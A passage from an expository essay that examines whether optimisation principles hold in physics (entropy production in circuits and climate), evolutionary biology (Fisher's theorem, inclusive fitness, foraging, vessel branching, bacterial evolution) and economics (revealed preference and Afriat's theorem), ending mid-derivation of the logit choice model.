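The metal bar does not follow the principle exactly. If its conductivity is constant and its ends are at 300 K and 400 K, the temperature at the middle is 350 K, but entropy production would be least if it were 346.4 K. With ends at 300 K and 310 K the discrepancy is only 0.04 K, so the principle is a good approximation "near equilibrium", where temperature differences are small. The discrepancy arises because constant conductivity does not give constant L, since the thermodynamic force is the gradient of 1/T and not of T.

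Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a more damaging counterexample in 1975, which Bruers, Maes and Netočný explain in *On the validity of entropy production principles for linear electrical circuits*. When a battery of voltage V charges a capacitor through a resistor R, the entropy production is (V − U)²/RT, where U is the capacitor's voltage. This is smallest at U = V, where the capacitor stops charging. If a coil replaces the capacitor, the entropy production is RI²/T, which is smallest when the current I is zero, but the steady current is V/R. The circuit is linear and can be arbitrarily close to equilibrium.

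The difference arises because reversing time changes the sign of a current but not of a voltage. Bruers and colleagues add the small random voltages that heat produces in any resistor and calculate how likely each long-run average is. For the capacitor, the probability of an average voltage falls exponentially with the entropy production at that voltage, so the most likely voltage is the one with the least entropy production, but this does not hold for the coil.

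They also obtain the correct current for the circuit with the coil from a maximum principle, by maximising entropy production subject to the condition that the resistor dissipates exactly the power that the battery supplies. That condition, RI² = VI, already limits the current to I = 0 or I = V/R, so the maximisation only selects the second. Bruers and colleagues conclude that the minimum and maximum principles do not differ fundamentally, that which one applies depends on the choice of variables, and that attempts to justify either exactly beyond the linear regime are "highly doubtful".

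### Maximum entropy production

The best-known maximum principle came from climate science. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge wanted to predict, without simulating winds and currents, how much heat the atmosphere and oceans carry from the tropics to the poles. He divided the Earth into bands of latitude and assumed that the heat flows make Σ γᵢ/Tᵢ as large as possible while the γᵢ add up to zero, where γᵢ is the heat that band i gains from the others and Tᵢ is its temperature. The resulting climate looked realistic.

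A toy model with two equal bands shows why entropy production peaks at an intermediate rate of heat transport. Suppose that without transport the tropics would be at 318 K and the poles at 258 K, and that each band radiates 2 more watts per square metre for every kelvin it warms. A transport of f watts per square metre then reduces the 60 K gap to 60 − f kelvin. Entropy production is zero at f = 0, because no heat moves, and at f = 60, because the temperatures are equal. It peaks near f = 30, where the gap is about half its original size.

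According to *Entropy production rates of the climate* (2020), Paltridge found the objective by searching widely for a climate variable whose maximum or minimum gave realistic heat flows, and later wrote that he had "stumbled upon" it. Such a search can find a law, but agreement with the data that guided the search is weak support for it. Christopher Essex objected in 1984 that Paltridge had left out the entropy produced in the radiation itself. *Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle* (2013) adds that Paltridge's model contains many ad hoc parameters and omits the planet's rotation, which climate scientists believe strongly affects temperatures at different latitudes.

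Dewar tried to supply the missing theory in 2003 by applying Jaynes's method to whole microscopic histories instead of states. He maximised the entropy of the distribution over histories, given the system's initial contents and the average flows across its boundary. The probability of a history that lasts a time τ and produces entropy at rate σ then includes the factor e^(τσ/2k). Dewar argued from this that the steady state is the one that produces the most entropy.

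The argument has met objections at each step. Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, applied it to a solvable model. Dewar had assumed that the number of likely paths grows with entropy production, but near equilibrium in this model the number shrinks as entropy production grows, so the derivation yields Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production. Bruers also showed that Paltridge's principle differs from Dewar's, because Paltridge maximised only the entropy produced by heat transport. If heat passes through two links in a row and the conductance of the second is unknown, then near equilibrium, maximising the entropy produced in the second link makes its conductance equal to that of the first, whereas maximising the total makes it infinite.

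Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, objected to the constraints from which Dewar's derivation starts. They give equal probability to any two paths with the same beginning and the same average flows. A speck of dust in water that starts and ends at rest may have hardly moved in between, or it may have shot off and stopped again. Its net energy change is zero either way, so the constraints make the two paths equally likely, but the standard theory of Brownian motion makes the violent path far less likely. Dewar could reply, with Jaynes, that a constraint is missing, but Paquette answers that nobody has a general principle for choosing the constraints far from equilibrium, and without one the derivation has no premises to start from.

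### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Ray and Boyd tested both principles on random networks of states, in which an outside source of energy drove some of the jumps between states. They found that the steady state minimises entropy production only if every state contributes equally to it. A driven cycle of three states generally missed the minimum, but large networks in which most states connect to most others came close. With 729 states, entropy production in the steady state was only about 5% above the minimum. In networks with about four links per state, the gap grew by orders of magnitude as the network grew. Slowing the jumps to and from a single state was enough to move a dense network's steady state well away from the minimum.

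The maximum principle did worse, because entropy production has no finite maximum in these networks. It becomes infinite when a reachable state has zero probability, which never happens in a steady state. Proponents can fairly answer that they mean a different maximum. *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics* (2025) compares only the "possible modes" of a system far from equilibrium. The principle's standard illustration is a pan of fluid heated from below, which beyond a certain temperature difference switches from conduction to rolling convection and carries more heat. But Rupe and Crutchfield (2023), in *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, point out that physicists already predict such transitions from the equations of fluid flow by calculating, without using entropy, when small disturbances start to grow.

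Recent papers that use the principle are also cautious. *A Pathway Selection Process for Dynamically Self-Organizing Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its simple proof may not show that the hypothesis always holds. In the simulations of *Hierarchical Autocatalytic Systems as a Bridge* (2026), entropy production reached only 0.275 of its maximum. The paper calls this consistent with a weaker version of the principle, which requires only that a system pass a critical threshold.

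The most favourable new evidence for maximum entropy production comes from Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They put silver flakes in alcohol between two electrodes, in series with a fixed resistor, and applied a voltage. The flakes linked into a conducting chain, and over 21 runs the final current averaged 96.6% of the maximum the resistor allowed. Because the supply voltage was constant, the whole circuit's entropy production came equally close to its maximum. When they connected two samples in parallel, usually only one formed a chain, because the first chain lowered the voltage across both.

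These measurements are precise, but a plainer explanation also fits them. The maximum is the current that would flow if the sample had no resistance, so anything that keeps lowering the resistance will bring the current close to it. An electric field that pulls metal flakes into chains is enough to do this. The result also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. At 0.966 of the maximum current, the chain's resistance is about 3.5% of the resistor's, and the entropy production inside the sample is only about 13% of its own possible maximum, which it passed as the resistance fell. Han and colleagues accept that any such principle must specify which system's entropy production it means.

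## Does natural selection make organisms optimal?

Natural selection can produce the appearance of choice without anyone choosing. The simplest case is a population of organisms that copy themselves exactly. Suppose half the bacteria in a flask multiply at a rate of 0.5 per hour and half at 0.3. After ten hours the faster type makes up 88% of the population, and after a day more than 99%, so nearly all the bacteria have the best growth rate available. Selection can only sort types that mutation has already produced, so the range of existing types constrains the result.

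### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The geneticist R. A. Fisher tried in 1930 to turn this into a general law. Let pᵢ be the share of type i in the population and fᵢ its growth rate, or fitness. The mean fitness is then f̄ = Σ pᵢfᵢ, and *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* splits its rate of change into two terms:

df̄/dt = Σ (dpᵢ/dt) fᵢ + Σ pᵢ (dfᵢ/dt).

A type's share grows at the rate pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), so the first term equals Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)², which is the variance of fitness and cannot be negative. In the flask the growth rates are fixed, so the second term is zero. Mean fitness, which starts at 0.4 per hour, therefore cannot fall.

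The second term matters when an organism's fitness depends on what others do. Suppose each animal meets a random partner, and a helper gives up 1 unit of fitness to give its partner 3. If a share x of the animals help, cheats, which don't help, have a fitness of 10 + 3x and helpers 9 + 3x. Cheats always do better, so the helpers die out, and mean fitness falls from 12 when everyone helps to 10 when nobody does. When half the animals are helpers, the first term is +0.25. But every animal loses fitness as helpers become scarcer, so the second term is −0.75 and mean fitness falls at a rate of 0.5.

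Fisher's theorem remains true throughout this decline because it concerns only part of the change. Fisher gave each gene variant in a sexual organism an average effect on fitness. As *Causal attribution by the chain rule* explains, the theorem gives the change in mean fitness due to changes in gene frequencies, with those average effects held constant. This part equals the additive genetic variance, which is the share of the variation in fitness that can be predicted by adding up the average effects. Fisher's fuller model also had terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) extended that model with terms for stabilising selection and new mutations.

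Some biologists think Fisher's part is the contribution of natural selection, which would mean that selection always pushes fitness upwards. Birch rejects this because selection often changes the average effects too. In the example, selection removed the helpers, so it also caused the loss that the theorem leaves out. The final population of cheats is still optimal in one sense, since no animal could do better by helping while the rest cheat, but mean fitness is at its lowest.

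### Genetic constraints and chance

Inheritance can stop the best type from taking over. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, while people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that people with one copy have a fitness of 1, people with no copy 0.9 and people with two copies 0.2. Selection then stabilises the sickle version at one in nine copies of the gene. With random mating, only about 20% of children in each generation are born with the best combination. Even if everyone started with one copy, a quarter of their children would have none and a quarter would have two.

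Mean fitness in this example is as high as random mating allows. This result holds for a single gene whose effects do not depend on its frequency, but not in general. Birch cites a 1964 model by the geneticist Patrick Moran in which two interacting genes make mean fitness fall over time, even though selection is the only force acting.

Chance, which geneticists call drift, also limits what selection can do. By a standard formula from population genetics, a new mutation has about a 0.61% chance of eventually spreading through a population of 100 breeding animals if it raises fitness by 0.1%, a 0.50% chance if it has no effect, and a 0.41% chance if it lowers fitness by 0.1%. In a population this small, selection does little to favour improvements over defects of this size.

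### Do organisms act as if maximising inclusive fitness?

A worker ant leaves few or no offspring, so it does not appear to maximise its own reproduction. W. D. Hamilton proposed that organisms instead appear to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an individual's actions on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by genetic relatedness r. An act that reduces the actor's offspring by c and increases a relative's by b raises inclusive fitness when rb > c. Full siblings have r = ½, so giving up one offspring to provide a sister with three more raises inclusive fitness.

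Alan Grafen, an Oxford biologist, tried to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising such a quantity. Grafen connected the equations for changing gene frequencies to the mathematics of optimisation through four theorems, or "links". According to one, if no selection is under way, and no available alternative would be favoured if it appeared, then every individual is behaving optimally. The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that a trait's fitness does not depend on how common the trait is. Grafen also excluded social behaviour at first, but later included it by taking inclusive fitness as the objective.

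The links are valid, but Okasha and Paternotte (2014) argue in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that these do not support the ecologists' assumption that selection will bring a population to the optimum. The links would remain true even if cases like the sickle-cell gene were everywhere and selection usually failed to reach the optimum. Okasha and Paternotte add that the success of research that assumes optimality may well be a good reason to assume it, but the support then comes from that evidence rather than from the theorems.

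Birch describes a more hopeful argument, Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar" theory, in which genetic obstacles to optimality are only temporary stops. A later mutation might give malaria resistance to everyone who carries it without causing sickle-cell disease. This can happen only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the right mutations occur, and no theorem can guarantee either condition.

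Defenders of inclusive fitness now mostly call it an approximation. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict gene frequencies correctly in a wider range of models. They still argue that social biology would be more or less impossible without inclusive fitness.

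Biologists still disagree about which quantity organisms seem designed to maximise. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring that an individual owes to help from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the individual must control the quantity and selection must favour genes that increase it. They argue that folk inclusive fitness fails both conditions because it counts the same help twice, once for the giver and once for the receiver. If an act reduces an individual's own offspring by 1 and gives its full siblings 1.5 more, double counting makes the act look worthwhile, but the gene for it would decline, since half of 1.5 is less than 1. Fromhage's group knows about the double counting and corrects for it by asking what would have happened if the actor had not acted, but Wild and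 West regard the double counting and the correction as two errors that cancel.

### Building an optimality model

Ecologists usually model behaviour without first settling these disputes. They choose a decision to study, an objective that should approximate fitness, and a set of constraints, then compare the best decision with what animals do. Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) is a standard example.

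A bird feeds on berry bushes, and each bush yields less the longer it stays. The decision is how long to stay, T, and the objective is the average number of berries per minute. The constraint is that flying to the next bush takes t minutes. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* lists further assumptions, among them that food comes in separate patches with nothing in between and that the forager knows how profitable the patches are. If g(T) is the number of berries eaten in T minutes, the average rate is g(T)/(t + T). Setting its derivative to zero gives

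g′(T) = g(T)/(t + T).

The left side is the current rate of gain and the right side is the average for the whole habitat, so the bird should leave when its current rate falls to the average.

Suppose a bush has 100 berries and g(T) = 100(1 − e^(−T/10)). If the flight takes 5 minutes, the best stay is 8.6 minutes. The bird has then eaten about 58 berries, and both its current rate and its average rate are 4.2 a minute. Leaving after 5 minutes or after 15 would give an average of about 3.9. If the flight takes 20 minutes, the best stay rises to 15 minutes and the average falls to 2.2. Doubling the berries on every bush doesn't change the best stay, because it doubles both sides of the equation. But if the bird finds a rare bush with only 50 berries in the habitat with 5-minute flights, it should leave after less than two minutes.

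*How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* describes uses of the theorem well beyond feeding, including how long males should copulate and when a virus should burst the cell it has infected. The theorem's best-known prediction is that animals stay longer in a patch when the journey between patches is longer. *Social resource foraging* tested this on three monkeys over 3,187 decisions to leave a patch. The relationship was in the predicted direction and very unlikely to be chance, but it was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.069. Of two departures picked at random, the one with the longer journey also has the longer stay about 53% of the time. The result is good evidence that travel time matters, but it does little to show that the monkeys were close to the optimum.

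A modeller can improve the fit by allowing the animal to be wrong about its surroundings. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* compares two versions of the theorem. One uses the real depletion rate and an estimate of each animal's real travel time. The other treats both numbers as the animal's beliefs and fits them to its behaviour. The fitted version may well be correct, since animals have to learn both numbers, but it is harder to refute.

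### Branching vessels

In 1926 the physiologist Cecil Murray applied the same reasoning to blood vessels. A wide vessel needs little pumping but holds a lot of blood, which the body must make and maintain. For a flow Q of fluid with viscosity η through a vessel of radius r and length L, the pumping power is 8ηLQ²/πr⁴. If blood costs m per unit of volume, the total cost is

8ηLQ²/πr⁴ + mπr²L.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

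Q = (π/4)√(m/η) r³.

The best flow is proportional to the cube of the radius. Blood that enters a fork must leave it, so the flows in the two branches add up to the flow in the parent vessel, and therefore

r₀³ = r₁³ + r₂³.

Under Murray's law, when a vessel splits into two equal branches, each should have 79% of the parent's radius. This ratio doesn't depend on m, the unknown metabolic power needed to maintain a unit volume of blood, so one can test the law without measuring m.

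At the optimum, pumping accounts for one third of the energy used and blood for two thirds. A vessel 10% too wide uses only 3.4% more energy than the best one. Selection on small errors is therefore weak, because energy use changes little near its minimum. Feynman's rough guess at an electric potential gave an accurate capacitance for the same reason. Vessels may correct larger errors. The drag of the blood on the vessel wall is proportional to Q/r³, so under Murray's law it is the same everywhere, and a vessel that widens when the drag is high and narrows when it is low will approach the optimum.

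Murray's law concerns the widths of branches. For their layout, biologists have often assumed that branching networks minimise their total length, as if they were made of thin wire. The shortest network that joins a set of points has only two-way forks, each flat with angles of 120°. Meng, Piazza and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Optimisation Governs the Local Design of Physical Networks*, checked these rules against three-dimensional scans of human neurons, fruit fly neurons, human lung arteries, tropical trees, corals and the small plant arabidopsis. Two-way forks were the most common junctions, making up 79% of those in the human neurons and 94% in arabidopsis. But all six kinds of network also had junctions with more branches, their forks were usually not flat, and the angles did not cluster at 120°.

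Meng and colleagues propose that the networks locally minimise surface area instead, with every branch keeping a minimum circumference. Without that condition, the branches would shrink to nothing, like the can with no volume to hold. They found that this problem has the same mathematics as one in string theory, which let them compute the solutions. Thin branches give almost the same layout as the shortest wiring. When the circumference exceeds about 0.83 times the distance between two forks, the forks merge into a single four-way junction. A side branch below a certain thickness should leave a straight main branch at a right angle.

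Right-angled sprouts appeared in all six kinds of network. Among forks whose two main branches were about equally thick, they made up 25.6% in the arteries, 52.8% in the corals and between 11% and 19% in the rest. Of 4,003 sprouts in the human neurons, 98% ended at a synapse, a contact with another neuron.

These results are strong evidence against length as the objective, but weaker evidence for surface area. Meng and colleagues note that the material in trees, corals and neurons fills their volume, and that in their simulations layouts with nearly the least surface also had nearly the least volume. The principle is also only local, and whole networks were on average 25% longer than the shortest possible. The theory also leaves out blood flow, which Murray's law is about.

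### Bacteria that evolve towards a prediction

Flux balance analysis applies optimisation to the chemistry of a cell. A modeller lists the cell's reactions, often hundreds of them, and assumes that the cell makes and uses each internal substance at the same rate. This assumption, called mass balance, is written Sv = 0, where v lists the reaction rates and S records how much of each substance each reaction makes or consumes. Limits on uptake bound some of the rates. Many combinations of rates still satisfy these conditions, and the modeller picks the one that gives the fastest growth.

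Suppose a cell can take in up to 10 units of glucose and 30 of oxygen an hour. Respiring a unit of glucose uses 6 units of oxygen and yields about 30 units of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, while fermenting it uses no oxygen and yields 2. If growth depends only on ATP, the cell grows fastest by respiring 5 units of glucose and fermenting 5, for a total of 160 units of ATP. An extra unit of oxygen would add 4.7 units of ATP and an extra unit of glucose would add 2, and these gains are called shadow prices. The method therefore predicts that a cell short of oxygen will ferment some of its glucose, without any information about how the cell controls its enzymes.

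Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002), in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*, tested whether selection brings real cells to the predicted optimum. On malate, the bacterium already grew as fast as the model allowed for the malate and oxygen it took up. On glycerol, which this strain had presumably never had to grow on, it grew far more slowly than predicted. They kept cultures growing on glycerol at 30 °C for 40 days, or about 700 generations, by repeatedly moving some of the cells to fresh medium before growth slowed. The growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour and reached the predicted optimum. A second culture took a slightly different route to nearly the same end point, and neither changed over a further 300 generations. A third, at 37 °C, also ended where the model predicted.

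This is impressive because Ibarra and colleagues did not adjust the model to the data. But the model predicts growth only for a given rate of uptake, not how fast a cell can take in food. On malate, succinate, acetate and glucose, growth also rose by 17% to 21%, mainly because the cells took in more food and oxygen. The experiment also selected directly for fast growth, so the objective was known, whereas in the wild it would be uncertain.

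A follow-up, *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004), deleted single genes. The strains evolved to grow 87% faster on average, and the model correctly predicted the final growth rate in 39 of 50 strains tested. A model can predict growth without correctly predicting the chemistry inside the cell. According to *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, two earlier studies that measured internal reaction rates found that replicate cultures changed in rather different ways.

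Flux balance analysis has also given wrong predictions. Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009) report in *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation* that the bacterium produces lactate even when glucose is scarce, although the model predicts a different kind of fermentation with a higher yield. They explain that the method can only predict states that get the most out of each unit of food, and not every organism maximises this yield.

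### Walkers in exoskeletons

People usually walk at the step rate that uses the least energy, which could result from evolution, years of practice or continual adjustment. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, distinguished between these explanations by changing which step rate used the least energy. Their subjects walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second, wearing motorised frames that resisted knee movement. On one day the resistance increased with step rate, so that slower steps used the least energy, and on another day this was reversed.

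For the first 12 minutes, the subjects kept to their usual rate of about 1.8 steps per second. The experimenters then had them try a wide range of rates for 15 minutes, partly by following a metronome. Afterwards the subjects chose to step 5.7% more slowly when fast steps were penalised, which saved 8.1% of the energy, and 6.9% faster when slow steps were penalised, which saved 4.0%. Rates 5% higher or lower than these saved no more energy. After following a metronome at other rates, the subjects returned to their new rate within seconds.

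The subjects could have had less resistance at the knee by walking at more extreme step rates, but they did not choose those rates, so they were not simply avoiding the motor's resistance. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this kind can rule out every other objective. An alternative objective would still have to predict shifts in the same directions and of about the same size.

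Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) report in *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization* that treadmill walkers usually need experience of the new energy costs before they adapt. Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) found in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation* that making the energy savings steeper does not start adaptation either. Somebody who recorded only the first 12 minutes, before the walkers adapted, would conclude that they were not minimising energy.

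### Deriving a gene network

All these models have a modest number of unknowns or a simple structure. Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, tried to derive a whole network of interacting genes. In a fruit fly embryo about two hours old, four "gap genes" switch on in overlapping bands from head to tail, and their protein levels provide each cell nucleus with information about its position. Three signals from the mother start the pattern, and the gap genes also regulate one another.

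Sokolowski and colleagues simulated this process with realistic random noise. They fixed the maximum rates at which the embryo can make the molecules, which left more than 50 unknown parameters, such as how strongly one gene represses another. Instead of fitting these to the observed pattern, they chose the values that maximised positional information, which measures how much the four protein levels reveal about a nucleus's position. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to tell which half of the embryo the nucleus is in.

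The best network near the real one reached 4.2 bits, about enough to place a nucleus in one of 18 equal segments. Estimates from real embryos are 4.2 to 4.3 bits. The network also reproduced most of the observed pattern and the main repressive interactions, such as that between the genes *hunchback* and *knirps*. Random parameter values reach 4 bits less than once in a million tries, so a typical network of this type would not match the embryo this closely. Networks with one or two gap genes never reached 4 bits. Networks with three could, but they left large errors in some places, and a fifth gene added little.

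The match shows that an optimum lies close to the real fly's pattern, but not that selection had to end there. Sokolowski and colleagues at first steered the search towards that pattern, and removed the steering only to check that they had found a true optimum. Unsteered searches repeatedly found similar patterns, but they also found many different networks that carry about as much information. Related species of fly may use some of these. Maximising positional information therefore rules out nearly every possible network, but something else, perhaps history or a further objective, must explain which of the remaining ones the fruit fly has.

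### The spandrels dispute

In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an optimal solution. They began with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has spandrels, although the mosaics in these fit so well that the building looks designed around them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are by-products of this kind, and that others result from drift or from the way bodies develop. They mainly criticised biologists for dividing an organism into traits, inventing a use for each, and replacing each failed story with another without considering that the trait might have no use.

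The distinction can be hard to apply, as the right-angled sprouts on neurons show. If Meng and colleagues are right, the sprouts are a by-product of minimising surface area, as spandrels are of arches, and neurons later came to use them for synapses. A biologist who saw only that 98% of them end at a synapse could easily conclude that selection had shaped them for that purpose.

Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models assume that selection has maximised fitness and are not meant to show that organisms are optimal. Modellers use them to test their other assumptions about which options the animal has, what constrains it, and whether a quantity such as energy per minute is a good substitute for fitness. When a prediction fails, the modeller learns that one of these assumptions was wrong, so on this view changing the model is ordinary science.

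The reply defends individual models well, but it implies that the method can't show that organisms are optimal, because it never tests optimality. It also doesn't answer Gould and Lewontin's complaint, which is much the same as Schoemaker's worry about adjustable objectives. The complaint doesn't apply to the glycerol experiment, because the prediction came first and the bacteria could have stopped evolving anywhere below it.

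## Do people maximise utility?

Biologists can count offspring, but nobody can count how much a shopper likes a basket of food. Economists give every basket a score, called its utility, and assume that people buy the highest-scoring basket they can afford. The score only represents a ranking. If one basket scores 18 and another 9, the shopper prefers the first but does not necessarily like it twice as much.

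Suppose apples cost 1 euro and pears 2 euros, a shopper has 12 euros to spend, and the utility of a apples and b pears is ab. With a multiplier for the budget, as for the can, the function to make stationary is

ab − λ(a + 2b − 12).

Varying a gives b = λ and varying b gives a = 2λ, so the shopper buys 6 apples and 3 pears, spending half the money on each fruit. Using the square root of ab as the utility instead ranks all baskets in the same order, so it leads to the same purchase. But the multiplier, which is the extra utility from one more euro, changes from 3 to about 0.35. Unlike the can's multiplier, which was a measurable amount of sheet metal, this one depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

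### Preferences from purchases

Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adjustable stories also applies to an economist who picks a utility function after seeing the purchases. In 1938 Paul Samuelson started a different approach, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces through the work of Houthakker, Afriat and Varian. Economists using this approach test whether any utility function could explain the purchases, instead of guessing one. If a person buys one basket when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that they like the first at least as much.

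Suppose that at the prices above, 1 euro for apples and 2 for pears, someone pays 5 euros for 1 apple and 2 pears. They could have had 2 apples and 1 pear for 4 euros. Later the prices swap, and the same person pays 5 euros for 2 apples and 1 pear, when 1 apple and 2 pears would have cost 4. Each time they turned down the other basket, which was cheaper and would have left money for more fruit. No fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both purchases.

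Contradictions can also run through a chain, as when purchases put basket A above B, B above C and C above A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out both direct and chained contradictions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states that for any two baskets A and B, if purchases reveal that A is preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then A must have cost at least as much as B at the prices when the person bought B.

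Sydney Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly someone fails the test, the critical cost efficiency index. A basket counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other cost no more than a fraction e of the money spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected basket always cost 4/5 as much as the chosen one, so the index is 4/5. Economists usually take this to mean that the person wasted up to a fifth of their money.

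The index can miss a violation when two baskets cost exactly the same. Someone who buys 2 apples and 2 pears at 1 euro each could have had 1 apple and 3 pears for the same 4 euros. If the price of pears then rises to 2 euros and they buy 1 apple and 3 pears for 7 euros, when the first basket would have cost 6, they violate GARP. The contradiction disappears for any e below 1, so the index is still 1. Andrews notes that "money pump" indices, which measure how much money a trader could extract from the contradiction, avoid this problem but can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

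### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the basket xₜ, and λₜ is the extra utility from one more euro on that occasion. For the two contradictory purchases, the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible.

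Now take a shopper who buys 3 apples and 1 pear at the first prices, and 1 apple and 3 pears at the second. Each basket costs 5 euros, and the other would have cost 7. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ 2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 2λ₂, and setting both utilities to 0 and both multipliers to 1 satisfies them. Afriat's construction then gives a utility for every basket, including those that the shopper never bought:

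U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For this shopper, U is the smaller of a + 2b − 5 and 2a + b − 5. The formula works because the last term is zero or negative for any basket affordable on occasion t, so that basket's utility cannot exceed uₜ. The inequalities ensure that the basket bought on that occasion reaches uₜ.

*Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that a function built this way is always increasing and concave, where concave roughly means that each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. So if any sensible utility function explains the purchases, a concave one does too. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) concludes that purchases on ordinary budgets cannot refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation.

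This is an early procedure for recovering an objective from data without guessing its form. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can solve them, but the answer is a set of functions. For example, the inequalities still hold if u₂ is 1.5 instead of 0, and the second basket then has a higher utility than the first. If both fruits cost 1 euro and the shopper had 4 euros, the original function would predict 2 apples and 2 pears, and the new one 1.25 apples and 2.75 pears. Engineers who use the theorem to study radar systems also describe the answer as a set of functions, as *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) does.

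### Random shoppers

Passing the test is weak evidence that people maximise utility if almost anyone would pass. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that even random behaviour can look rational. Suppose shoppers each spend a random share of their money on apples, with every share equally likely. On average they spend half, so when the price of apples doubles, the average purchase halves. This average is exactly what a maximiser of ab would buy.

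*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) uses random choosers as a benchmark for tests like GARP. With the two 5-euro budgets above, a random shopper has a one in three chance on each occasion of picking a basket that would have been cheaper on the other. Failing the test requires this to happen both times, so only one random shopper in nine fails. If the tester allows waste of up to 10%, only about 7% fail. If the shopper had 10 euros on the second occasion, nobody could fail, because the second budget would include everything in the first. Household spending records often have this problem, since incomes grow and successive budgets rarely cross.

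Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the usual burden of proof. Their test assumes that a consumer behaves randomly unless the data show behaviour close to utility maximisation.

### How consistent people are

Experimenters can choose budgets that cross often. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this with members of a large panel of Dutch households, who each made 25 choices equivalent to dividing money between two risky assets. Their 2011 working paper reports an average efficiency index of 0.881. About 45% of subjects scored above 0.95, and 22.8% of those had no violations. Many of the violations were small enough to be slips of the hand, but the average still means that people wasted up to 12% of what they could have earned.

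Subjects with low incomes wasted 3.3 percentage points more than those with high incomes, and old subjects 5.1 points more than young ones. Households in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 15% to 19% more wealth, and this association remained after controlling for income, education and family structure. That makes it more likely that the index measures something about decisions outside the laboratory, although people who are careful in experiments may simply also be careful with money.

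A high score does not show that someone chose well. A person who always spends half the budget on each asset satisfies GARP perfectly, because that split maximises ab. They may have weighed the risks, or they may have followed a rule of thumb without looking at the prices.

### From individuals to markets

Even if every individual maximised utility, their combined purchases might not look like those of a utility maximiser. Suppose Anna eats only pears and Ben only apples. When apples cost 1 euro and pears 2, Anna has 4 euros and Ben has 1, so together they buy 1 apple and 2 pears. If the prices and their incomes both swap, they buy 2 apples and 1 pear. These are the two contradictory purchases from before, although Anna and Ben each have consistent tastes.

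Incomes change with prices because people earn their incomes by selling things. The general result concerns excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. Sonnenschein's *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) showed that, within some range of relative prices, any polynomial can be the excess demand for a good in an economy of utility maximisers. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended this to nearly any continuous function. The main remaining restriction is Walras's law, which says that excess demands, valued at current prices, add up to zero because the value of each person's purchases must equal their income. Quah concludes that little can be said beyond continuity and this law. Economists can recover more structure by making assumptions about how tastes and incomes are distributed, but those assumptions do not follow from maximisation.

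Market data are therefore poor evidence of whether individuals maximise utility. Becker's random shoppers look like a maximiser on average, while Anna and Ben do not, even though each of them maximises.

### Noisy choice

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice, which a fixed ranking without ties can't explain. Random utility models add noise, so that option i has utility Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ, where uᵢ is fixed, εᵢ is drawn at random for each choice, and τ sets the amount of noise. The person picks the option with the largest Uᵢ. In the logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, each εᵢ independently follows a Gumbel distribution, so the probability that it is below z is exp(−e⁻ᶻ).

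The probability of choosing option 1 then has a simple form. Given ε₁, option j loses if εⱼ is below ε₁ + (u₁ − uⱼ)/τ. Multiplying these probabilities, averaging over ε₁ and substituting s = e^(−ε₁) gives

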